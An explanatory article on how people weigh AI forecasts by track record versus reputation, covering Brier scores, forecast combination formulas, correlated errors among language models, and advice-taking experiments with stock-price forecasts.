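# Track records and reputation in how people come to rely on AI forecasts

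## What it means to rely on an AI forecast

An AI forecaster is a computer system that issues predictions that people can later check. The term covers both a regression model that projects a shop's sales and a language model that searches the web and estimates the probability that a ceasefire will hold. By late 2026, the best language-model systems forecast standard political and economic questions about as well as the best people, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) similarly found that professionals led the top systems by a statistically insignificant margin. Leading human forecasters use AI for research, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Traders bet with these systems, and members of the public can buy a forecast for a few dollars. Buyers must decide how far to rely on a forecast, and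 they may go by how accurate the system has been or by what its name and presumed expertise suggest.

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried out an AI forecasting system for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some philanthropists had started a project to end the common cold and similar infections, and he asked how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 of credits, cited 212 sources and returned 7%. A rival system from Preseen returned 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone with a measured record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave 5–10%.

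Suppose a donor has read about the project and put its chance at 25% before seeing any of these figures. She can stay at 25%, adopt the 7%, or settle somewhere between, and her choice may determine whether she gives money.

### Two grounds for moving, and what counts as moving

People may rely on an AI forecast because of the system's track record, meaning how its past forecasts compare with what happened, or because of its reputation, meaning what they believe about its skill from its name, maker, status or label without having seen its results. A reputation may fairly summarize a record that somebody else has checked, which is useful to a donor who has one afternoon and cannot audit every adviser, but it may also rest on the label alone. Alexander expects AI forecasters to get some trust from the label. When a human forecaster gives a candidate an 11% chance, people often object that the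 figure is too precise to be honest. He thinks they will accept such a figure from a machine because science fiction has taught them that machines think that way. He also expects that a brand such as Preseen's could gain the standing of a famous election forecaster like Nate Silver, so that anyone could cite it and have the citation taken seriously. Both expectations are conjectures about the public, and either could come true without the public having seen a score.

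Reliance is how far a person's final forecast or decision moves because of the advice. If the donor ends at 16%, she has moved half the way from her own 25% to the system's 7%. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, follows Lee and See's earlier definition in distinguishing reliance, which is observable behaviour, from trust, an attitude that researchers measure with questionnaires and interviews. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures in use, notes that more trust does not necessarily bring more reliance, and that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much.

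People can rely on a forecast without trusting it. As a young statistician in the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless and warned his superiors against using them. The reply was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but "needs them for planning purposes" (Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock, *About this Issue*, Cato Unbound, 2011).

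Alexander describes an opposite case, in which he asked the two AI forecasters about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers, a cause his own movement was funding. They put the chances at 1% and 2.2%. He kept hoping, reasoning that such systems had not proved themselves on questions of this kind, though he admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they challenged his worldview. On a questionnaire, he would still have come across as someone who trusts AI forecasts. It is unclear whether he was wrong to hold out, because he reports elsewhere that both human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress, so a good record on elections may deserve little weight on a question about AI policy. The aim is therefore to match reliance to the system's accuracy on the kind of question being asked, rather than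 to increase reliance for its own sake.

### Scoring a probability forecast

Judging whether reliance matches accuracy requires a way to score probabilities, which are seldom simply right or wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. The invented record below has four questions.

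| Question | Outcome | AI forecast | Squared error | User's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the governing party win the election? | Yes (1) | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Will the ceasefire hold until June? | No (0) | 30% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Will oil end the year above $80? | No (0) | 60% | 0.36 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Will a hurricane strike the city? | No (0) | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
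| **Brier score** | | | **0.125** | | **0.165** |

The AI forecaster has the better score, although it missed by more on oil. A pundit who answers 100%, 0%, 100% and 0% gets three of the four questions right, but his one miss adds a full point to his total. He averages 0.25, the same as someone who answered 50% to every question. Scores like these can only be used to compare forecasters who faced the same questions, since anyone can score near zero by forecasting near-certain events such as the sunrise.

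Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration cannot be judged from the four questions in the table, because no probability occurs more than once in either column. Over a long record, poor calibration can be obvious. For example, in a 2017 interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when the political experts he had studied were 90% confident of an event, it happened more like 70% of the time.

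A calibrated forecaster may still be of little use. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), but her forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Another forecaster says 70% on a third of the days and 10% on the rest, and is calibrated at both figures. She scores 0.13 because her forecasts also distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely.

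### Why one outcome shows so little

The donor put the chance that colds would halve by 2040 at 25%, and the AI forecaster put it at 7%, so they gave the opposite result chances of 75% and 93%. If colds have not halved by then, the result will favour the AI only slightly, by 93 to 75, or about 1.24 to 1. If they have halved, it will favour the donor by 25 to 7. That would be stronger evidence, but about seven in every hundred 7% forecasts from a perfectly calibrated system would also come true.

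Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it takes to distinguish skill from luck when outcomes are scarce. They compared a forecaster who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly with a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead and a 12.5% chance of being behind; otherwise they are tied. It takes 24 elections, or 96 years, before the forecaster has a 95% chance of holding the better record. A forecaster with 95% accuracy would need six elections. Distinguishing two good forecasters takes far longer. A perfectly calibrated one with 89% accuracy needs 2,588 years to pull reliably ahead of a rival with 85%. Fifty state results from one election provide much less information than fifty independent outcomes would, because a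 polling error in one state tends to recur in others.

Berry (2024) replied in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia* that various statistical methods can evaluate these forecasts in a timely way, and that forecasts which have held up over many election cycles are probably informative. Presidential elections are an extreme case because they produce only one national outcome every four years. Evidence about accuracy accumulates much faster for a system that answers hundreds of varied questions a year.

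Its users seldom see that evidence. They see the answer to their own question, and they learn whether it was any good only at resolution, when it is officially settled whether the event happened. Organisers of forecasting contests can pick questions that resolve soon. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* reports that questions in the tournament the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015 typically resolved within 12 months, which let the sponsor check accuracy. The donor can't choose a nearer date, because she needs to know about 2040.

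Gardner and Tetlock count weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professionals ever studied and attribute this to explicit predictions and quick, clear feedback. The public gets the same feedback, because anyone who reads a rain forecast in the morning knows by evening whether it rained. But for most questions about politics, business or technology, the answer comes late, and by then few people remember the forecast. Gardner and Tetlock observe that people around the world eagerly read *The Economist*'s predictions each December and then forget them.

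### Seers, suckers and scored experts

If users rarely learn how accurate their advisers are, a market in forecasts could flourish without accuracy. In *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, Armstrong (1980) argued that this does happen. However strong the evidence against seers, he wrote, "suckers will pay for the existence of seers". He gathered studies from finance, psychology, medicine and other fields that compared expertise with accuracy in forecasting change. He found that a little expertise helped, but that more added almost nothing. In one study, psychology trainees predicted clients' answers to personality tests better than untrained undergraduates did, but people with doctorates did no better than the trainees. Armstrong therefore advised hiring the cheapest expert.

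A forecaster's reputation can differ from his record. Hamilton, an editor of the *Wall Street Journal*, had become known as a successful forecaster of the stock market. In 1933 Alfred Cowles went through 255 of Hamilton's editorials and found 90 forecasts of a change in the market between 1902 and 1929. Of these, 45 were correct and 45 were wrong.

Armstrong suggested that clients may keep paying for advice to protect themselves from blame, since a manager who consulted the best authority available is not at fault when events turn out badly. He cited a New York study in which 87% of the courts accepted psychiatrists' diagnoses of which mental patients were dangerous, although numerous studies had shown that psychiatrists could not tell. The same motive could also apply to advice from an AI. Clients may also pay for advice without relying on it. The administrators of six Michigan hospitals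 commissioned forecasts of how many beds they would need, were satisfied only where the figures matched their preconceptions, otherwise ignored them, and ended up with 50% too many beds.

Armstrong relied heavily on evidence from finance, where prices already reflect much of what experts know, and he acknowledged that the theory might not hold in every field. He also excluded judgements about present conditions, where he thought experts were useful. He therefore concluded that the burden of proof was on the experts.

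According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that the most highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. So he asked some 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, for political predictions that could be checked against events. Collins describes a typical question in *Expert Political judgment*. It had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, holding its position or gaining at the next election, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. Over about twenty years, Tetlock gathered some 28,000 predictions. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same.

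Eminence did not make experts more accurate, and may have made them less so. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes the critic Louis Menand's account of the findings, in which the better-known and more self-assured experts were less accurate. Tetlock's explanation starts with how the experts thought. Those he called hedgehogs explained everything by one big idea and spoke with great confidence, while those he called foxes drew on many sources and hedged. The foxes forecast better, but the hedgehogs got more airtime. In *the problem with punditry*, Tetlock reports that experts inclined to optimistic ten-year scenarios gave them a 65% chance, when only 15% came true. Pessimistic experts gave theirs a 70% chance, when 12% came true. Hardly any of them faced consequences, because nobody was tracking their accuracy. Reputation was misleading, since a viewer who picked the more famous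 pundit would on average have picked the worse forecaster.

Tetlock's remedy was to keep score in public. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research arm of the US intelligence community, began doing this on a large scale. Five university-based teams competed to forecast hundreds of geopolitical questions, and the team with the best Brier score won. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) describe how their team, the Good Judgment Project, won in each of the four years. The project, which Tetlock helped to lead, recruited volunteers from all over the world, trained them, put some in teams, and gave more weight to the forecasts of those with better track records. Each year it also picked the most accurate 2%, whom it called superforecasters.

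These results partly support Armstrong and partly correct him. Some people forecast political events better than others, and politically knowledgeable volunteers were among the more accurate, but the project identified its superforecasters by scoring their forecasts on resolved questions. Alexander and others now use "AI superforecasters" as the name for a class of product, and a customer who sees that name without the scores has only a reputation to rely on.

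## How much weight a track record deserves

The donor who put the chance at 25% and then saw an AI forecast of 7% could settle anywhere between the two. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, showed how to weight two forecasts of the same quantity so that the combined forecast has as little error as possible. Most forecasters count their paper among the founding works of the field, according to Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*. Bates and Granger tried the method on airline passenger data, basing the weights on each forecast's past errors. Their method therefore shows how much reliance a track record justifies, so it can be used to judge whether users rely on an AI too much or too little.

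### The weight that minimises error

Take a shop manager who forecasts weekly sales and then sees an AI forecast. Her errors have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 10 units and the AI's have one of 5, and neither runs too high or too low on average. She moves a fraction *w* of the way from her own figure to the AI's. Researchers call this fraction her advice shift; it is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. Her final error is then a mixture of the two original errors, and its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is

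(1 − w)²s² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)rsa

where *s* is her standard deviation, *a* is the AI's and *r* is the correlation between their errors. The first term shrinks as she moves and the second grows. The third reflects the errors they share, which mixing cannot cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight on the AI:

w = (s² − rsa) / (s² + a² − 2rsa)

| How far she moves | Error SD if errors are unrelated | Error SD if correlation is 0.5 |
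|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 40% | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 80% | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If the errors are unrelated, the best weight on the AI's forecast is 0.8. The manager is only half as accurate as the AI, but her errors offset some of its errors, so combining the two forecasts is more accurate than using the AI's alone. If she moves only 40% of the way toward the AI's figure, her typical error is about 40% larger than it would be at the best weight. Any move between 60% and 100% does at least as well as adopting the AI's figure.

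At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI's forecast is 1, and her own forecast adds nothing. At higher correlations, the formula gives a weight greater than 1, which would move her final figure past the AI's and further from her own. Correlation estimates are seldom accurate enough to justify this.

The right weight therefore depends on how much a user's errors overlap with the AI's. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten language models with prediction markets, where traders' bets set a price that serves as a probability. The sizes of the models' errors and the markets' errors correlated at only 0.19 to 0.41, which suggests that averaging their forecasts would improve accuracy somewhat. A user who consulted an AI before making her first estimate probably shares more of its errors than the markets did.

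*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) offers some support for a weight close to 1. It reports a tournament in which people and language models ranked business ventures before anyone knew how they would turn out. Combining the best human's ranking with the best model's predicted the results less well than the model's ranking alone. The study combined them using standard rules, such as Borda counts, that weight each ranking equally. The table shows the same effect at 50%, where the manager does worse than the AI alone even if their errors are unrelated. The finding is evidence against giving the human half the weight, but it leaves open whether a smaller share would have helped.

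### The record as a limited sample

Users have to estimate these error sizes from past forecasts. For probability forecasts, the two Brier scores replace the variances, and the average product of the errors replaces *rsa*. On the invented four-question record in the previous section, the formula gives the AI a weight of 1.3, so the user would have to go past the AI's forecast on every question. Four questions are too few to support that conclusion. Even with longer records, weights computed this way often fail to beat a simple average on new data, a problem economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes a partial remedy.

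A more cautious method starts from what the user had reason to believe before she saw the record. Suppose she is comparing an AI forecaster with herself on yes-or-no questions. The AI's advantage is her Brier score minus its score, so a positive number favours the AI. She expects an advantage of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.02, based on the maker's name and what she knows of similar systems. This is her prior, and it is where reputation should enter the calculation.

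The record then shows an advantage of 0.05. On single questions the advantage varies widely, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so an average over *n* independent questions has a variance of 0.15²/n. If both uncertainties follow the normal bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average of the prior and the record, and the record's share of the weight is

0.02² / (0.02² + 0.15²/n)

After 50 questions, the track record gets 47% of the weight and the estimate is 0.034. After 500 questions, the record gets 90% and the estimate is 0.047. The prior from reputation carries as much weight as 56 questions. A vaguer prior, with a standard deviation of 0.04, would carry as much weight as 14 questions.

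The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest between people and AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus, has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. With the figures above, a user who sees one season's result should move about halfway from her prior to the observed score, and less if many of the questions depend on the same event.

Even longer records can mislead when the true differences in skill are small. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems on real questions as they resolve and compares them with superforecasters. New systems first appear on a preliminary leaderboard, after at least 225 questions have resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters' median on that leaderboard in March 2026, but only one was by mid-April. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters'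 forecasts, called the early leads noise.

The updating formula shows how this can happen. With the prior above, a record of 225 questions would get 80% of the weight, but it would get 20% if the user expected a top AI and the superforecasters to differ by only about 0.005. A user could be cautious about the early leads without assuming that AI would stay behind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard by July.

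A user who picks the leader from a long table should discount its lead further, because the top forecaster tends to have been lucky as well as good. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. On market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, 442 of them scored worse than the market price they received with the question. None beat that price once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested.

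### When reputation is good evidence

When a track record is short, reputation is a reasonable guide if it has some connection with accuracy. The name of a system's underlying language model has been a useful indicator of accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, found that performance in the first four quarters of the site's AI contests depended mainly on whether a system used a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Simple programs that relied on a single query to such a model placed in the top five.

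By the autumn of 2025, however, 34 of 39 surveyed entrants were using a frontier model, and differences in the surrounding software were becoming noticeable. Knowing the name of the model was then little help in judging which entrant was better.

Reputation also helps a user judge a new version from the same maker. Suppose the maker replaces the AI that has the 500-question record, and its updates typically change the advantage by about 0.02 in either direction. The user can start the new version at the old estimate of 0.047, with a standard deviation of about 0.021. If the new version then shows no advantage over its first 50 questions, her estimate falls to about 0.024. This approach uses the evidence from the earlier version but still lets her detect a decline, which she could miss if she assumed nothing had changed.

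A system can also get worse without an update, as its training data becomes outdated. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark on which language models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years. Searching for recent news reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

It is a mistake to rely on reputation when a long, relevant record contradicts it. If the AI had trailed the user by 0.05 over 500 questions, her estimate would be −0.043, and the maker's reputation would barely affect it. A user can also count the same evidence twice, for example by treating a system's fame and its contest score as separate evidence when it is famous because it won that contest. Some reputations are also poor priors, as fame was among the experts Tetlock studied.

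### Records on other kinds of question

These calculations assume that the record covers the kind of question the user is asking. If it covers another kind, the AI's advantage may differ between the two. Suppose that difference has a standard deviation of 0.03. Its variance, 0.03², adds to the sampling variance, and the record's weight after 500 questions drops from 90% to 30%. In this example, even an endless record on the other kind of question would count for no more than 25 questions of the right kind.

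It is hard to measure how much accuracy varies between topics, partly because some topics are harder than others. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) tested four language models on questions in six categories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.12 on geopolitics and 0.31 on finance, and GPT-5 scored 0.14 and 0.26. These figures are a rough guide at best, because each category had only 25 questions and the models had no web search.

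ForecastBench offers a better comparison because it includes human forecasters on both of its question types. Dataset questions come from time series such as share prices and interest rates, while market questions more often need judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment reported that in April 2026 the best AI's Brier score on market questions was about 0.059, against 0.039 for the superforecasters (lower is better). AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July one from Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions too. A user who took the May dataset results as a sign that AI had also caught up on market questions would have been about two months early. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the comparison involves extrapolation, because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

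The right weight can change even within one market. *TimeSeek* found that when Claude disagreed with a price by more than 20 percentage points, Claude won 81% of the time if the price was near 50%, but only 20% of the time if traders were almost certain.

#### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters.

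In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested conditional forecasts in simulated worlds, where they could replay events. They ran eight games of Freeciv, in which civilisations compete, up to turn 60, then continued each game 1,000 times from that point to learn how likely later events were. Twenty-four language models read a report on a game and made a forecast, learned one true fact about what happened later, and forecast again. When the fact made a real difference, the models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often revised by the wrong amount, and on average their forecasts did not improve. None beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used the frequency of similar events in other games.

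The game itself was probably part of the trouble, since no model beat that kind of baseline on ordinary Freeciv questions of middling probability either. In a disease simulator, all 23 models that Lee and colleagues ranked beat a baseline that ignored a vaccination campaign. So conditional forecasts seem to vary in difficulty as much as ordinary ones do.

Many users want to know what their own action would change. If voters turn to the Democrats because the economy is already weak, a Democratic win may predict a bad economy without causing it. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* therefore directs customers to a separate tool when they control the condition, such as how much to fund a project. The donor controls her gift and needs to know how much it would raise the chance of success. She will see only what happens after the choice she makes, so a record of real outcomes cannot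 directly score a forecast of the difference her gift would make.

#### Forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitics. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), they and the general public underestimated AI progress between early 2025 and late 2026 the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. In September, OpenAI published a solution that AI had found to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

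The pattern is less uniform for 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the median forecasts in a survey as mostly good. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, for example, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where the median was 62% and AI reached 82%.

The later misses are also not independent. Todd traces many of his own to uncertainty about whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue, and one wrong answer to that question could make a dozen forecasts wrong. The evidence justifies giving a geopolitical record less weight on questions about AI, but it is weaker than the number of misses suggests.

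If a forecaster's past errors run in one direction, users can also adjust new forecasts to correct for this. Todd found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that a reader would have done well to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Bates and Granger's formula assumes that both forecasts are unbiased, so users should correct for bias before choosing weights.

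### Shared errors among AI forecasters

A user may consult several AI systems and feel reassured when they agree. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of them has an error correlation of *r*, their average is only as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are worth 1.18 independent ones. Spiro gives about 1.3, which is really the limit that an unlimited number of such models would approach.

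Spiro ran the models in 2025 on questions that had resolved as early as 2019, so their training data may have included some of the answers. Removing the 27% of questions that looked most suspect left the mean correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. The models' errors on a question are also all measured against the same outcome, so two forecasters who say 50% to everything have identical errors, even if they share no false belief. The correlation therefore shows how little averaging can improve the Brier score, but it overstates how much the models share particular mistakes.

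Other measurements also point to substantial overlap in models' errors. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared six models on 1,152 events that happened after their training data ended and found a mean correlation of 0.62 between their squared errors. Among the four Claude models it was 0.75. On events from before the cutoff, the correlations were lower, at 0.42 and 0.53, so the errors overlapped more on the kind of question users would ask. On multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Someone who consults only the most reputable systems may therefore be choosing the ones whose errors overlap most.

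The shop manager might consult three AI forecasters, each with an error standard deviation of 5 units, whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 with one another. If her own errors are unrelated to theirs, she should move 83% of the way from her own forecast to their average. If she treats the three as independent, she will move 92% of the way, which makes her forecast only slightly less accurate. But she will expect a typical error of about 2.8 units when it is about 4.3, so she may order too little spare stock.

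Overlapping errors have limited the gains from combining forecasts. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined 28 models, which cut the error by 34% relative to a simple baseline. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that unbiased models with independent errors would have cut it by 97%.

For a user choosing a second AI forecaster, how it differs from the first matters as well as how accurate it is. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts per question among five models, using 113 questions from a Metaculus contest. The best mixture included Grok 4, which ranked third on its own. Leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect ones earn 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because either could largely replace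 the other. The researchers, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, chose the best mixture on the same questions they used to score it, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) learned the weights from separate data. They compared 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In 11 of the groups, a pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one. Adding more forecasters to a pair did not consistently improve the result.

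## Measuring whether users follow the record or the reputation

Bates and Granger's formula gives how far a user should move towards an AI forecast. Psychologists study how far people actually move, and why, using an experiment called the judge–adviser system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced, according to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*. One person, the judge, receives advice from an adviser she usually doesn't know and then makes a judgement herself.

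With forecasts, the participant makes a first forecast, sees the advice and then makes a final forecast. Suppose the shop manager expects to sell 100 units next week, an AI forecasts 140, and she changes her figure to 110. She has moved 10 of the 40 units towards the AI's forecast, so her advice shift is 0.25. Without her first forecast, we couldn't tell whether the advice had moved her or she had already expected to sell 110. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that studies of this kind typically find an average shift of about 0.3, so people tend to favour their own judgement.

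The method needs a change when the answer is yes or no, because people can't move partway from one to the other. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants predicted something about a person from a profile and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read an AI's prediction and explanation, and did both again. A change in confidence can show that the advice had an effect even when the answer stays the same. Participants also had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, to check that they had read the advice.

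### Separating the two causes

An advice shift measures how far someone moved, but not why. If a user moves most of the way towards a famous AI's forecast, she may be responding to its past accuracy, to its name, or to a figure that seemed plausible anyway. Outside the laboratory these causes are hard to separate, because accurate systems tend to become famous. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 independent samples and ran separate analyses for advisers whose advice participants perceived as high, neutral or low quality. That grouping alone can't show whether participants based their perception on a record or on a label.

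An experimenter can separate the effects of record and reputation by giving every group the same advice on the same questions, so that only beliefs about the source differ. To test the record, she randomly assigns people to see either accurate or inaccurate past forecasts from the adviser. To test reputation, she hides the record and varies the label. She can also vary both at once, which produces four groups. In two of them the label and record conflict, because a prestigious adviser has done badly or one without prestige has done well, and the forecasts people make in these groups show which cue they follow.

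### Stock prices, an analyst and a taxi driver

In *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting*, Önkal, Gönül and colleagues (2017) ran all of these tests in four experiments. They distinguished experienced credibility, which a source earns from accuracy the user has seen, from presumed credibility, which people give a source because of its status.

The first experiment tested the record alone, with 107 business students at Bilkent University in Ankara. The students looked at charts that each showed 30 weeks of weekly closing prices for a real company on the Istanbul Stock Exchange. The charts left out the company's name and the dates, so the students couldn't use anything they knew about the company.

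Seventy-two students gained experience of the adviser from 12 charts. Each chart showed the adviser's price forecast for week 31, a range that was supposed to contain the price with 90% probability, and the actual price. For 38 of these students, the forecasts missed by 2.94% on average, and 10 of the 12 ranges contained the price. For the other 34, the forecasts missed by 14.94% on average, and only 2 ranges contained it. Both groups then saw a summary of the adviser's performance. The remaining 35 students saw the same charts and actual prices without any forecasts.

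All the students then forecast 12 new stocks, saw the advice and revised their forecasts if they wished. Everyone received the same advice, which was moderately accurate, with an average error of 9.10%. The students never learned how these stocks turned out, so they could not revise their opinion of the adviser during the task.

People who had seen a good record had an average advice shift of 0.42. The average was 0.18 for those who had seen a poor record and for those who had seen none. The researchers had predicted that even a poor record would give the adviser more influence than no record, but they found no sign of this in the advice shifts.

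The second experiment tested status alone. Another 93 students forecast the same 12 stocks without seeing any record. For 34 of them, a label attributed the advice to "a well-known financial analyst with extensive knowledge of stock price forecasting". For 31, it named a taxi driver, a fairly plausible source in Turkey, where taxi drivers often discuss the economy with passengers. The other 28 saw no label. The average advice shift was 0.47 for the analyst, 0.24 for the taxi driver and 0.40 for the unlabelled advice. Only the difference between the analyst and the taxi driver was statistically significant.

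Önkal and colleagues concluded that a good record increases the influence of advice and low status reduces it, while a poor record and high status have no effect. They suggest that people assume advice on a screen is credible until they have a reason to doubt it.

This conclusion depends heavily on the two comparison groups. Both received unlabelled advice about the same 12 stocks from a source with no record, yet the average shift was 0.18 in one group and 0.40 in the other. If 0.40 were the baseline for both experiments, a good record would add only 0.02 and a poor one would subtract 0.22, which reverses the finding about records. The first experiment's own comparison group is the fairer baseline for that experiment, because its members had seen 12 price outcomes before starting, like the other students there. But the asymmetry is in doubt when the baseline varies so much between experiments.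 The differences between good and poor records (0.24) and between analyst and taxi driver (0.23) do not depend on the baseline, and they are almost equal.

### When the record and the label conflict

The third experiment varied both cues, dividing 65 new students into four groups of 15 to 18. Each group first saw either a good or a poor record, then saw either the analyst or the taxi driver named as the source of each new forecast. The fourth experiment repeated this with 82 professionals in groups of 20 or 21. They worked in sectors such as banking, energy and defence, regularly gave or received financial advice, and had about ten years' experience on average.

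| Label | Record | Students' advice shift | Professionals' advice shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | Good | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Financial analyst | Poor | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Taxi driver | Good | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Taxi driver | Poor | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The average effect of the record is the mean of the two good-record figures minus the mean of the two poor-record figures. For students this is 0.385 minus 0.155, or 0.23. The average effect of status is the mean of the analyst's two figures minus the mean of the taxi driver's two. The ranges below are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the test statistics that Önkal and colleagues published.

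| Participants | Effect of a good record | Effect of the analyst label |
|---|---|---|
| 65 students | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) | 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.17) |
| 82 professionals | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.17) | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) |

Önkal and colleagues compared the results with five possible patterns. Under Armstrong's seer-sucker theory, people follow status whatever the record. They might instead follow only the record, or the two influences might add up. In the fourth pattern, an adviser who does better than expected gains extra influence. In the fifth, any mismatch between status and record reduces influence because people dislike finding that their assumptions were wrong. The researchers concluded that the students followed only the record, while for the professionals the influences of status and record added up.

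Among the professionals, the analyst label raised the advice shift by 0.11 whether the record was good or poor, and a good record raised it by 0.09 under either label. It is less certain that the students ignored status, because the range for their status effect includes the professionals' figure of 0.11. Among students who had seen a good record, the advice shift was 0.15 higher for the analyst than for the taxi driver, but with groups of 18 and 16 people, the experiment could not distinguish that gap from chance.

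The two groups differed more clearly in how they treated the record. When the adviser had a poor record, the students moved only about 0.15 of the way towards the advice under either label, while the professionals still moved 0.36 of the way towards the analyst and 0.25 towards the taxi driver. So the evidence that professionals responded less to accuracy is stronger than the evidence that they were more impressed by status.

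#### Why the professionals still heeded status

Önkal and colleagues suggest that the professionals paid attention to the adviser's status because they were aware of their own. Experience in finance may also have made the professionals less surprised when a prestigious forecaster did badly.

They may also have had a better reason to discount the record, since twelve forecasts are a small sample and luck plays a large part in stock prices. But that justifies following the analyst only if well-known analysts forecast prices better, and Önkal and colleagues point out that there is little empirical evidence that they do.

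Some of the changes to the forecasts may have had nothing to do with credibility. The professionals changed at least 79% of their price forecasts in every group, while the students changed only about 43% after a poor record. People recruited for their expertise may feel expected to adjust forecasts. In field studies, professional forecasters also made many small, unnecessary changes to statistical forecasts, apparently to show that they were doing their job. The experiment did not test these explanations directly.

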